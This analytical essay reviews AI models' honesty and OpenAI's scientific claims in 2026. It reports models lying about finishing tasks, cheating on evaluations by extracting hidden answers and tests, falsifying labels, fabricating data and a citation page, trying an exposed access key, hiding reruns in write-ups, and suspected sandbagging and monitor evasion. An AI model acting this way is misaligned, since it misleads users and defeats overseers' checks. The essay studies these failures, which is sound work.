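Before GPT-5.5's release, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave it an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this kind. OpenAI had found GPT-5.5's individual factual claims more reliable than GPT-5.4's, so better factual accuracy evidently did not make the model more honest about its work.

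OpenAI found a related problem when it had GPT-5.5 redo parts of internal coding sessions. The model was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own. If an agent reports that it validated a dataset when it only found a file that somebody else had labelled as validated, a researcher could believe the data has had one more check than it has.

GPT-5.6 Sol was worse in some respects. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested it on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it inserted code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. Sol's score depended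 heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

METR was measuring cheating, which a model could in principle do openly. But if a model gets its score by finding the answer key, the score is misleading unless the report mentions the answer key.

OpenAI tested Sol on real coding tasks from its employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol took actions it should not have, sometimes lied to users, and did this far more often than GPT-5.5. The highest rate OpenAI reported for any kind of misbehaviour was about 0.25% of tasks. This is far below Apollo's 29%, mainly because ordinary coding tasks can usually be completed, so Sol can honestly report success.

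### What changed with GPT-6

For Astra's release in September 2026, OpenAI reported two tests of honesty towards users. The first counted misleading statements in the model's final report on a coding task, such as false claims to have completed an action or verified a result. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. The second test gave the model a task that would normally require a web search, but no working search tool. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

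These ratios don't show how often either model misled the user, because a fourfold difference could mean 80% against 20% or 0.4% against 0.1%. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card posted on LessWrong, describes Sol's rates in OpenAI's charts as remarkably high and adds that Sol usually did not report the broken search tool. If "usually" means more than half the time, Astra failed to report it in roughly 5% to 10% of cases. The commentary calls Astra's result on the coding tasks "a lot better but not great". Astra's rate on those tasks was at most 25%, because a higher rate would put Sol's above 100%.

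Both models should do better in ordinary use than in these tests. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products.

Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra. On slightly updated versions of the same tests, GPT-6 Sol's rates were just over one-eighth and just over one-sixteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the improvement did not depend on using the largest model.

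Apollo's test of Astra was closer to scientific work. It simulated a research project on the welfare of AI models and had the model being tested label data. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. Because Sol had only 100 runs, its true rate could be from about 27% to 46%, but even the lower figure is more than 150 times Astra's. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. In the runs where Astra did falsify labels, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a person who asked about them, or withheld a correction.

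OpenAI also simulated Astra's use inside the company by having Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 past coding tasks while an automated monitor looked for misbehaviour. Serious cases were rare for both models, but the monitor flagged milder misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. The milder category covers many kinds of conduct, but OpenAI's examples are overstating confidence and overclaiming success, both of which a humble model should avoid. Astra did better than Sol by this measure, but the gap was much smaller than the tenfold and fourfold differences.

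There is also some doubt about how much the better scores prove. In 51% of Apollo's test samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. OpenAI's monitor has a different weakness: it relies partly on reading the model's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

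The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom *GPT-6 Astra* quotes, was not encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero. He thought this suggested that OpenAI had covered up particular problems without changing their causes. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that general techniques long in development had produced the gains, and that the gains also appeared in tests of deception and in simulated everyday use.

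The results on honesty fit Chen's account better than Greenblatt's, since misleading coding reports fell to about a quarter of their former rate, not to zero. But the commentary points out that Astra improved most where lying was least likely to work. A user who asked for a web search will probably notice that there wasn't one, while a researcher is much less likely to notice that an agent ran 19 other analyses.

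### The September 2026 disclosures

Two weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour that it had not necessarily explained or fixed. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the first six reports, which cover the previous six months. Three involve false or misleading accounts of research.

In one case, an unreleased model had to provide information about a lake and cite a source. It got the data with a Python program, but the data had no web page of its own to link to, so the model tried to upload the information to a new web address and cite that.

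This is harder to catch than the invented references Weil had warned about in 2025, which a quick search exposes. Here the link would have worked and the page would have contained the right figures, so a reader who followed it would have found apparent confirmation. The data may even have been correct, but the link falsely implied that somebody other than the model had published it.

In another case, a model in training was looking for income figures for residents of a California county. It tried to register on the county's website with a throwaway email address, then tried an access key somebody had left exposed online. When neither worked, it made up plausible numbers.

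The third involved GPT-5.6 Sol during its training. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress so that a later instance of itself can continue. Sol's summaries sometimes included instructions to deceive the user. In one case, the user needed historical information that wasn't available, and the instructions were to make it up and "Be transparent only if asked."

That instruction shows that the summary, at least, separated the invented information from the real information. Training the model to judge its own knowledge better would not have helped, because it already had the relevant fact. A scientist who asked directly whether the figures were real might have got an honest answer, but few people think to ask that about every number.

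These are individual incidents, and two of the three involved models that OpenAI never released in that form. They can't show how often a scientist using ChatGPT would encounter this behaviour.

### Misleading research write-ups

A write-up can also mislead without containing a false statement. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found this when it tested whether models could do a whole research project. It asked them to invent a new technique for post-training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

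GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and report what they found. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on SDPO.

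On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But its technique made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods it had access to. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so a model that repeats a run often enough will eventually get a high score. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless technique will look about 1.5 points better than average. In Epoch's transcripts, both models recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved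 versions of the model being trained).

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail techniques that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye don't claim that the write-ups contained outright falsehoods. They leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent.

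One extra sentence giving the number of runs would have told a reader about the reruns, which more cautious wording would not have done. A confession might have included that number, since Sol evidently knew what it was doing and the task called for a better technique rather than a luckier score.

Epoch also tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but it did not mention SDPO or any other source in its write-up. Astra had been more honest than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but here it presented existing work as its own. Someone who didn't know the paper could have mistaken the method for a discovery. The other newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative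 results. It claimed one change as its main novelty, though that change added little to its score.

The study involved one research problem and a handful of models, so it can't show how often write-ups mislead. But because they can mislead, Owen and Bye had to check every claim, and they point out that this undercuts the value of giving the research to a model.

An agent could also mislead a scientist by holding back effort. *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Marcus Williams, an OpenAI employee, who wrote when Astra came out that he was very worried it was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like. Even if an agent that did this accurately listed every step it took, the scientist would still think the problem was harder than it is.

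## How OpenAI presents its models' discoveries

### The Erdős posts of October 2025

In October 2025, a year before Epoch AI found Astra building on SDPO without naming it, people at OpenAI made a similar mistake in describing GPT-5's work. Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others, and colleagues posted similar claims. The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who pointed out that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil and his colleagues deleted their posts.

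Anyone who announces that a model has solved an open problem is claiming that the answer is correct, that it is new and that the model produced it. The answers here were correct, but other people had already worked them out and published them, so they were neither new nor produced by GPT-5.

This mistake is easy to make with a model that is better at searching the literature than at proving results. Suppose a list has 100 problems marked as open, but ten of them have forgotten solutions in obscure papers. A model finds eight of those papers and proves two of the other 90 problems. Eight of its ten solutions are old, even though 90% of the list was open. The better the model is at searching, the less readers can infer from an "open" label about where its answer came from.

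People wrote the posts, so training GPT-5 to word its answers more carefully would not have prevented them. Finding a lost solution is useful, as Weil argued in the January interview. The posts would have been accurate, and still fairly impressive, if they had said GPT-5 was good at finding answers the experts had overlooked.

### The case studies of November 2025

A month later, in its case-study paper on GPT-5, OpenAI made the distinction that the posts had missed, sorting its examples into known results that the model had rediscovered, work that scientists and the model had done together, and new results obtained with AI. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5 does not run projects or solve scientific problems autonomously.

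One example was another Erdős problem, and this time OpenAI divided the credit between the mathematicians and GPT-5. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were stuck on the final step of a proof. GPT-5 gave them an idea about how one odd number breaks the pattern, and they used it to complete the proof.

OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5 can miss subtleties a specialist would notice, and that its success can depend on whether the user gives it a warm-up problem. That dependence affects how much credit the model deserves for a result, as well as how reliable it is. Lupsasca could choose a good warm-up for his black hole equation because he already knew the answer, and a scientist who didn't might have stopped at the model's first reply.

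The paper was less cautious in places. OpenAI wrote that the model had suggested an experiment that "proved" its explanation of the change in immune cells, a strong word for a single experiment in biology. Because OpenAI chose the cases for their success, they showed what GPT-5 could do but not how often it would do it.

### First Proof and the unit distance problem

The solutions to the First Proof questions of February 2026 had been kept secret, so there was no doubt about whether a model's solutions were new. They could still be wrong, and OpenAI's first count of six solved problems fell to five almost immediately after it published its attempts.

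One failure among six solutions doesn't show that OpenAI was overconfident. If each solution had a 90% chance of being right, there was still a 47% chance that at least one would fail (1 − 0.9⁶). If the other five hold up, 83% of the solutions OpenAI endorsed were correct. Weil gave a figure of 10 to 15% for the solutions a model claims on the Erdős problems. These figures measure different things, because people at OpenAI had sorted the First Proof attempts into likely successes and likely failures before anyone outside saw them, while Weil's mathematicians still needed someone to do that sorting.

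OpenAI took more care with its next major result. In May, one of its general-purpose models disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A well-chosen square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. Because this exponent doesn't shrink, these arrangements eventually beat the grid by an arbitrarily large factor.

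According to *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026), OpenAI announced that external mathematicians had reviewed its model's solution. Nine mathematicians verified the proof and, according to the personal website Mentat, also rewrote it. One of them, the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation if humans had submitted it.

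There was also good evidence of the model's authorship. Its prompt contained the problem and no hints, and in a record of its reasoning, it turns from geometry to algebraic number theory around page 39. Other mathematicians soon built on the construction, and one of their papers showed that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

### A dispute over credit

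At the start of August, OpenAI announced ten more results, this time from an internal version of Astra. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, and the first proof that "non-sofic" groups exist. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and a sofic group is one that finite groups can approximate in a particular way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then wrote each argument in Lean.

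The original announcement also said that other mathematicians working on the problems had made "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison (2026) quoted this the same day.

Experts who read the nearly 250 pages disagreed with how OpenAI presented the results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was at first stunned by the result on non-sofic groups, but he and some colleagues then found that its key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019.

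This time the model had proved new theorems, unlike in the October posts, which announced old answers as new. But parts of the method had already appeared in earlier papers, and those papers also contradict the claim that a decade had passed without progress.

The two mathematicians disagreed about who was to blame. Miller saw a deliberate, systematic pattern that pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed a publicity operation aimed at sounding as impressive as possible. An omission like the one Miller described can also be unintentional, because a model can learn an argument from its training text without learning who came up with it. But people at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts, and any of them could have looked for earlier work before claiming there was none.

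OpenAI changed the wording of the announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. Taking responsibility for correctness did not answer the complaint, which was about credit. Lean can't settle who deserves credit either, because it only checks whether each step follows.

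In the announcement, OpenAI treated attribution as a question of whether to credit a person or a machine. It argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The same principle would require the company to name the people whose arguments the system had reused.

The most modest description of the August results was in a data file that few people would open. According to noze, the file was released with the proofs and lists twelve main theorems, exactly where each one appears in the code, and the axioms used. It gives their review status as "agent-reviewed", which means that peer review had not yet begun. For a mathematician who wanted to know what OpenAI had established, the file was more useful than the announcement.

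Willison also noticed that OpenAI did not report how many problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI said the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 to find. If the model had also failed on 90 problems at the same average cost, the ten solutions would really have cost about $20,000. The number of failures also matters for judging the model's skill, since ten successes in twelve attempts would be much better evidence of skill than ten in a thousand.

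### The 722 manuscripts

In its next big release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It therefore published results on about 9% of them. These figures don't measure the model's humility, which depends on how many of the other 3,600 or so problems it also claimed to have solved.

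In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had drawn on advice from an independent group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It set out procedures for revising and citing the papers, published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimated that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also promised better citations in future releases.

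OpenAI did not present the manuscripts as finished work. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports a warning in the accompanying notes that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the mathematicians advising the company as calling the release "The beginning, not the completion".

The first mistakes turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. An article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026), adds that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. The revisions included repaired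 proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions.

### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

Nobody can check 722 research papers in a day, so the three errors are only the ones that somebody happened to find first. The share of papers that were wrong may be higher than 0.4% (three out of 722).

The total of 722 also mixes papers with and without Lean code. According to Xena, about 45% came with some, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. The correctness of the other roughly 400 papers depended on the model and whoever had read them. If 5% of those 400, or 20 papers, contained a serious error, and readers had properly checked 60 of the 400 by the next day, they would have found three bad papers on average. Three withdrawals are therefore compatible with 20 bad papers in the release.

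Counting withdrawals also leaves out the errors that OpenAI could fix. Anyone who relied on one of those papers before its proof was repaired would have relied on a faulty argument. But the three withdrawals all came from a single mistake, so counting each one exaggerates how often the model made that kind of mistake. The number of failed papers is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust a paper, while a developer trying to improve the model needs the number of separate mistakes.

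To estimate the rate of serious errors, experts would have to check every step of a random sample of papers. If two papers in a sample of 50 had serious errors, the best estimate would be 4%, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.5% to 14%. Even for papers with Lean code, someone would need to check that the code proves what the paper claims. Xena noted in November that nobody had yet done this systematically for the release.

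An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by 金融界 said that the company welcomed scrutiny and that the process was iterative, as with other research manuscripts. Mathematicians do post drafts and correct them, but a human author usually posts a handful of papers a year, after months of work on each, so colleagues can keep up with the corrections.

Some mathematicians objected to the scale of the release, regardless of its accuracy. A group campaigning to protect mathematics as a human activity said that nobody had asked for this work, and that publishing over 700 documents at once was a display of power rather than of scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement. Better labels would not address this objection, because they would not reduce the time it takes to read all 722 papers.

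### Manuscripts as "raw research data"

OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced results in three fields. In mathematics, its model had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves concentrate. This conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. In computer science, the model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly certain logic problems become harder as they grow. In physics, it had shown that some of the quantum theories used to describe particles are mathematically well defined.

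OpenAI wrote in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that these manuscripts "are best understood as a form of raw research data". In a laboratory, raw data are measurements that nobody has analysed yet. The point of the comparison is that people still have work to do after a proof is found, even though a proof is normally the end of a piece of research. A correct proof may be hard to follow, may not explain why the theorem is true, and may leave its relation to earlier work unclear.

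On the same page, OpenAI used the unhedged heading "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false". The two statements are compatible if "raw" describes how well the result is understood rather than whether it is true. This is more informative than a tentative tone throughout, because specialists can see that OpenAI thinks the result is right and that the explanation still needs their work.

The label could also become an excuse for not crediting earlier work, since nobody expects raw data to come with references the way a mathematics paper does. If OpenAI announces the theorem under its own name without acknowledgements, it gets the attention and leaves other people the slow work of finding out who else deserves credit.

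To make the manuscripts more useful, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study them. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), each of the three groups had to understand and verify the proof, write an explanation people could follow, check which earlier work it drew on, and decide how to make the material public.

The experts advised a different release strategy for each field. For mathematics, OpenAI immediately published the written proof and a Lean version so that anyone could check them. For physics, a committee withheld the proof while reviewing it. The computer scientists made their own arrangements for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

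Publishing a proof at once lets the most people work on it and gives nobody a head start, but some of them may build on a mistake. Holding it back avoids that, but everyone else then has to take the result on trust. The physics result had both problems for a while, because OpenAI had announced it and the public still didn't have the proof more than a week later.

### The Yang–Mills committee

The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the physics committee of five specialists. Its first task was the proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theories describe how the carriers of forces such as the strong nuclear force behave. Physicists have used them successfully for decades without a proof that the equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions. Such a proof is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half concerns the masses of the theory's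 particles.

A computer had already checked the proof. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agrees with the written one.

Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem of this kind establishes that a theory with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short, a different theory might also satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

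OpenAI's claim turned out to be true, but OpenAI still overclaimed by announcing more than its own test could support. Catching this took people who knew what a physicist means by Yang–Mills theory, because rerunning Lean could not have revealed it.

The committee also complained that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Miller had made much the same complaint in August, and OpenAI had promised better citations less than three weeks before it announced the physics result. The shepherds had agreed to look for this kind of problem, among other things, and they did find it, but by then the announcement was a month old. Many more people will have read the announcement than will read the committee's correction.

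After this experience, Douglas and colleagues thought that a committee like theirs should hold material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be released with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to the way preprint server moderators hold submitted papers for a few days. But their decision to withhold the proof had been controversial, and they did not think that the people who apply such a policy should also set it.

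The committee will not start delaying releases until physicists have discussed the matter openly. It released all of OpenAI's remaining material the same day, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew of. These labels are more useful than a general warning about possible errors because they show physicists which results nobody has checked and where to start looking.

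### Modesty about stronger models

In January, when Weil spoke of humility, he did not think models were ready to make game-changing discoveries, but that view lasted less than a year. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that, after the unit distance result in May, an internal OpenAI system produced a proof in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, a longstanding question about the equations for moving fluids. The results on waves, computation and Yang–Mills theory followed in October.

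This weakens one argument for presenting results modestly. When perhaps 30 of a model's 200 solutions were correct, a mathematician could reasonably treat each one as a suggestion. But if OpenAI now called a proof that Lean and five specialists have checked "something to consider", it would understate the evidence, and some researchers might waste months on a question that already has an answer.

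But some kinds of overclaiming do more harm as models get stronger. People are more likely to build on announcements from a source that is usually right than from one that is often wrong, so an error can spread before anyone notices it. The sign error in October had already spread to two other papers in the same release.

Checking also takes longer as the results accumulate. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the roughly 400 October papers without Lean code, one person working full time would need about 15 years. More Lean code would shorten this considerably, but it would not speed up finding out whose ideas a proof uses, which is the part of the work that went wrong most often in OpenAI's 2026 announcements. Tracing those ideas takes a reader who knows the literature, and for some of these problems there may be only a few dozen such people.

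OpenAI has become more careful in its announcements to say which part of a result is uncertain. In November, Newsroom America reported on a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. OpenAI said the agents identified possible mechanisms for scientists to test. A year earlier, it had written that an experiment "proved" GPT-5's idea about immune cells.

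The same is true of the blog for scientists that OpenAI started that month. OpenAI said in *Our new blog for science* that it would explain how to check the work and where a method falls short. An early post is titled "A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice". The Standard Model is the main theory of particle physics, and a lattice is a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. The summary in OpenAI's *Science* calls the definition a "candidate" and credits GPT-6 Astra with having "helped turn the idea into a detailed proof". The word "candidate" signals that, even if the proof is sound, physicists still have to decide whether the definition captures the theory they use.

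## OpenAI's tools for scientists and how scientists check the output

Most scientists use OpenAI's models through its products, so a humbler model would have to indicate uncertainty there, or OpenAI would have to make the output easier to check. In 2026 the company gave researchers a writing tool, a biology model, a programme of free access and a blog.

### Prism

OpenAI launched Prism on 27 January, the day after Weil's interview appeared. *Introducing Prism* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a free online editor, with GPT-5.2 built in, for LaTeX, the typesetting system many mathematicians and physicists use for their papers. The model could see the whole manuscript, so an author could ask it to revise an argument, look for related work or turn a whiteboard sketch into an equation. OpenAI wrote nothing on that page about how the model would show uncertainty.

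Prism offered authors some help with checking their work. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* recommends asking the model to look for "errors or gaps in logic", or running a paper review for factual feedback. The product page, *Prism*, advertised help to "check reasoning". But if GPT-5.2 had also drafted the passage, it would have been reviewing its own work, and experiments with other models suggest that it would have been too lenient.

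Prism also used red and yellow markers in the margin to flag faults in the LaTeX code. A similar marker beside any reference the model failed to find would have helped authors catch invented ones.

Prism lasted less than three months as a separate project. WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reported on 17 April that OpenAI was closing Prism and planned to build its features into the Codex desktop app. According to The Decoder, this was part of a plan to combine several apps into one. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a closing date, and it still offered Prism on its help page in June and on its product page in July. By the time GPT-6 was out, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery*, an overview of its tools for researchers, no longer listed Prism.

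### GPT-Rosalind

The day before WIRED's report, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that only approved organisations can use. Of the company's 2026 releases for scientists, it came closest to Weil's aim. Slashdot's *OpenAI Starts Offering a Biology-Tuned LLM* quotes an Ars Technica report that OpenAI had tuned the model to be more sceptical, to counter sycophancy and overenthusiasm. Scientists should therefore be more likely to get a warning when a drug target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, is a bad one.

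Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* cites OpenAI's figure of 10 to 15 years from choosing a drug target to approval, and reports that only one in ten drugs entering clinical trials is approved. An assistant that encourages a chemist to pursue a poor target could waste years of work.

OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), does not mention the scepticism, though, and OpenAI published no measurement of it. The page reports how well the model does on tasks such as analysing biological data and designing reagents for cloning DNA. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a later version, includes capability tests in medicinal chemistry, genomics, applied research and laboratory work, but no separate test of scepticism.

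Without such a test, it is hard to know whether the tuning helped. Suppose a company has 100 possible targets, of which ten are good, and a model recommends 60, including eight of the good ones. If the tuning makes the model reject half of those 60 roughly at random, it will recommend 30 targets, about four of them good. The company has fewer targets to test, but it has lost about four of the eight good ones and the success rate is still 13%. If the tuning makes the model better at recognising bad targets, it might recommend 30 and keep all eight good ones, for a success rate of 27%. Both models would seem equally sceptical to a user. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to report how many good targets and how many bad ones the model rejects.

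In a test reported at launch, OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, asked GPT-Rosalind to predict the function of unpublished RNA sequences. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, but a scientist who didn't have the correct answers would have to work out which of the ten was best.

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the June version scored 21.6% on GeneBench, a test of long analyses of genetic data, compared with 20.4% for GPT-5.5. In medicinal chemistry it scored 27.5%, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5.5. These tests are hard, but GPT-Rosalind still failed nearly four out of five of the genetic analyses, so users need it to flag the ones they should distrust.

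In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, explained that outside experts wrote the grading criteria, a separate group of experts checked them, and GPT-5.5 did the grading. GPT-5.5 was therefore grading its own answers and those of a model that shares some of its abilities. Detailed criteria leave less to the grader's judgement, but they may not remove models' tendency to accept mistakes like their own.

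### Warnings about specific steps

The plugins OpenAI released alongside GPT-Rosalind do more to show uncertainty. They are add-ons for Codex that connect a model to scientific databases and software, and anyone can use them with OpenAI's ordinary models.

One workflow prepares data on which genes are active in individual cells. According to OpenAI's June announcement, it keeps a record of how it filtered and labelled the cells, and reports obstacles such as missing software for detecting doublets (pairs of cells that the equipment recorded as one). Another workflow, for samples that contain many cells, returns its results with a record of where they came from and "explicit caveats".

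If the plugin displays a warning that it could not look for doublets, a biologist knows which check is missing and can run it. She could not learn this from a phrase like "Here's something to consider." This kind of warning is also easier to get right than a probability, because a program can check whether software is installed but can't look up whether a proposed mechanism is wrong.

OpenAI later put these tools into Rosalind Workbench, which it released as a research preview. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, a scientist approves the analysis plan before it runs, sees where the evidence agrees and what is missing, and identifies which targets need further validation. These features could direct a scientist's attention to the weak parts of an answer, which is much of what Weil wanted. OpenAI describes their purpose but gives no results on how often they pick out the right parts.

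Some drug companies work in a way that relies less on the model's judgement of itself. Buntz says teams doing regulated work often have a model write a program to convert their data instead of converting it directly. They can then test the program and get the same output every time. A company with 10,000 records to convert has to check one program instead of 10,000 answers. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's life sciences product lead, agreed that models are good at writing such programs and tests for them.

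### Free access and a blog

In late July, OpenAI began a programme that gives academics free access to its best models. Its announcement, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, describes places for 10,000 researchers that summer and a plan to reach 100,000 through 2027. Participants get training and specialist help, and OpenAI wants them to report where its models "fall short". The announcement does not mention how the models would show their confidence, or how a researcher should tell a sound answer from a doubtful one.

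According to the same announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its Pro version solved 31.5% of the tasks on GeneBench Pro, which involves complex analysis of biological data. A mathematician and a geneticist with the same free account should therefore trust the model to very different degrees, at least on problems as hard as these.

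In one example OpenAI gave, the computer scientists Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye worked with GPT-5.5 Pro on a proof about how fast computers can solve certain geometry problems, then carefully checked and improved the results without relying on the model. Not every task is checked this carefully, and the amount to check is growing. Among researchers in the same field, the heaviest users were almost twice as likely as the rest to hand over work that would take a person four hours or more. Such work made up nearly 7% of their requests.

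By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined the programme, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI raised its target to 200,000 and planned to start accepting new applications on 23 November.

The science blog, which OpenAI started on 15 November, leaves more of the checking to scientists. Its promised advice could help them judge the output better, even if the models never learn to express doubt well. But a blog post can only warn about types of task, so a mathematician would still have to find the weak lemma in a particular answer.

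### How often scientists follow up

On 16 November, OpenAI published a study of how academics in the programme used its models. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in seven fields, including biology, physics and engineering. About 250 of the scientists also answered a survey. To protect privacy, automated classifiers sorted the messages by activity, and the researchers saw only the categories.

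Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. About 68% of the scientists had also used the models for research ideas, defined in the study as sending at least three messages on the subject. According to 智东西, scientists asked for a research question in 23% of those messages and supplied a question to work on or an idea to improve in another 71%. This resembles the conversation between colleagues that Weil had in mind.

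Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. The share of answers that somebody verified independently could be well above or well below a third. A request for a shorter paragraph would count as a revision. Asking the model to check its own answer also counts, though it is one of the weaker ways to find a mistake. The figure excludes checks made outside the chat, such as reading the cited paper or repeating the calculation by hand.

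Within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often when the request called for greater expertise. This is reassuring if the models make the most mistakes on those requests, but it might only mean that difficult requests produce answers that need more polishing. Because scientists know how difficult a request is before they see the reply, the pattern is not evidence that they were responding to signs of doubt in what the model wrote.

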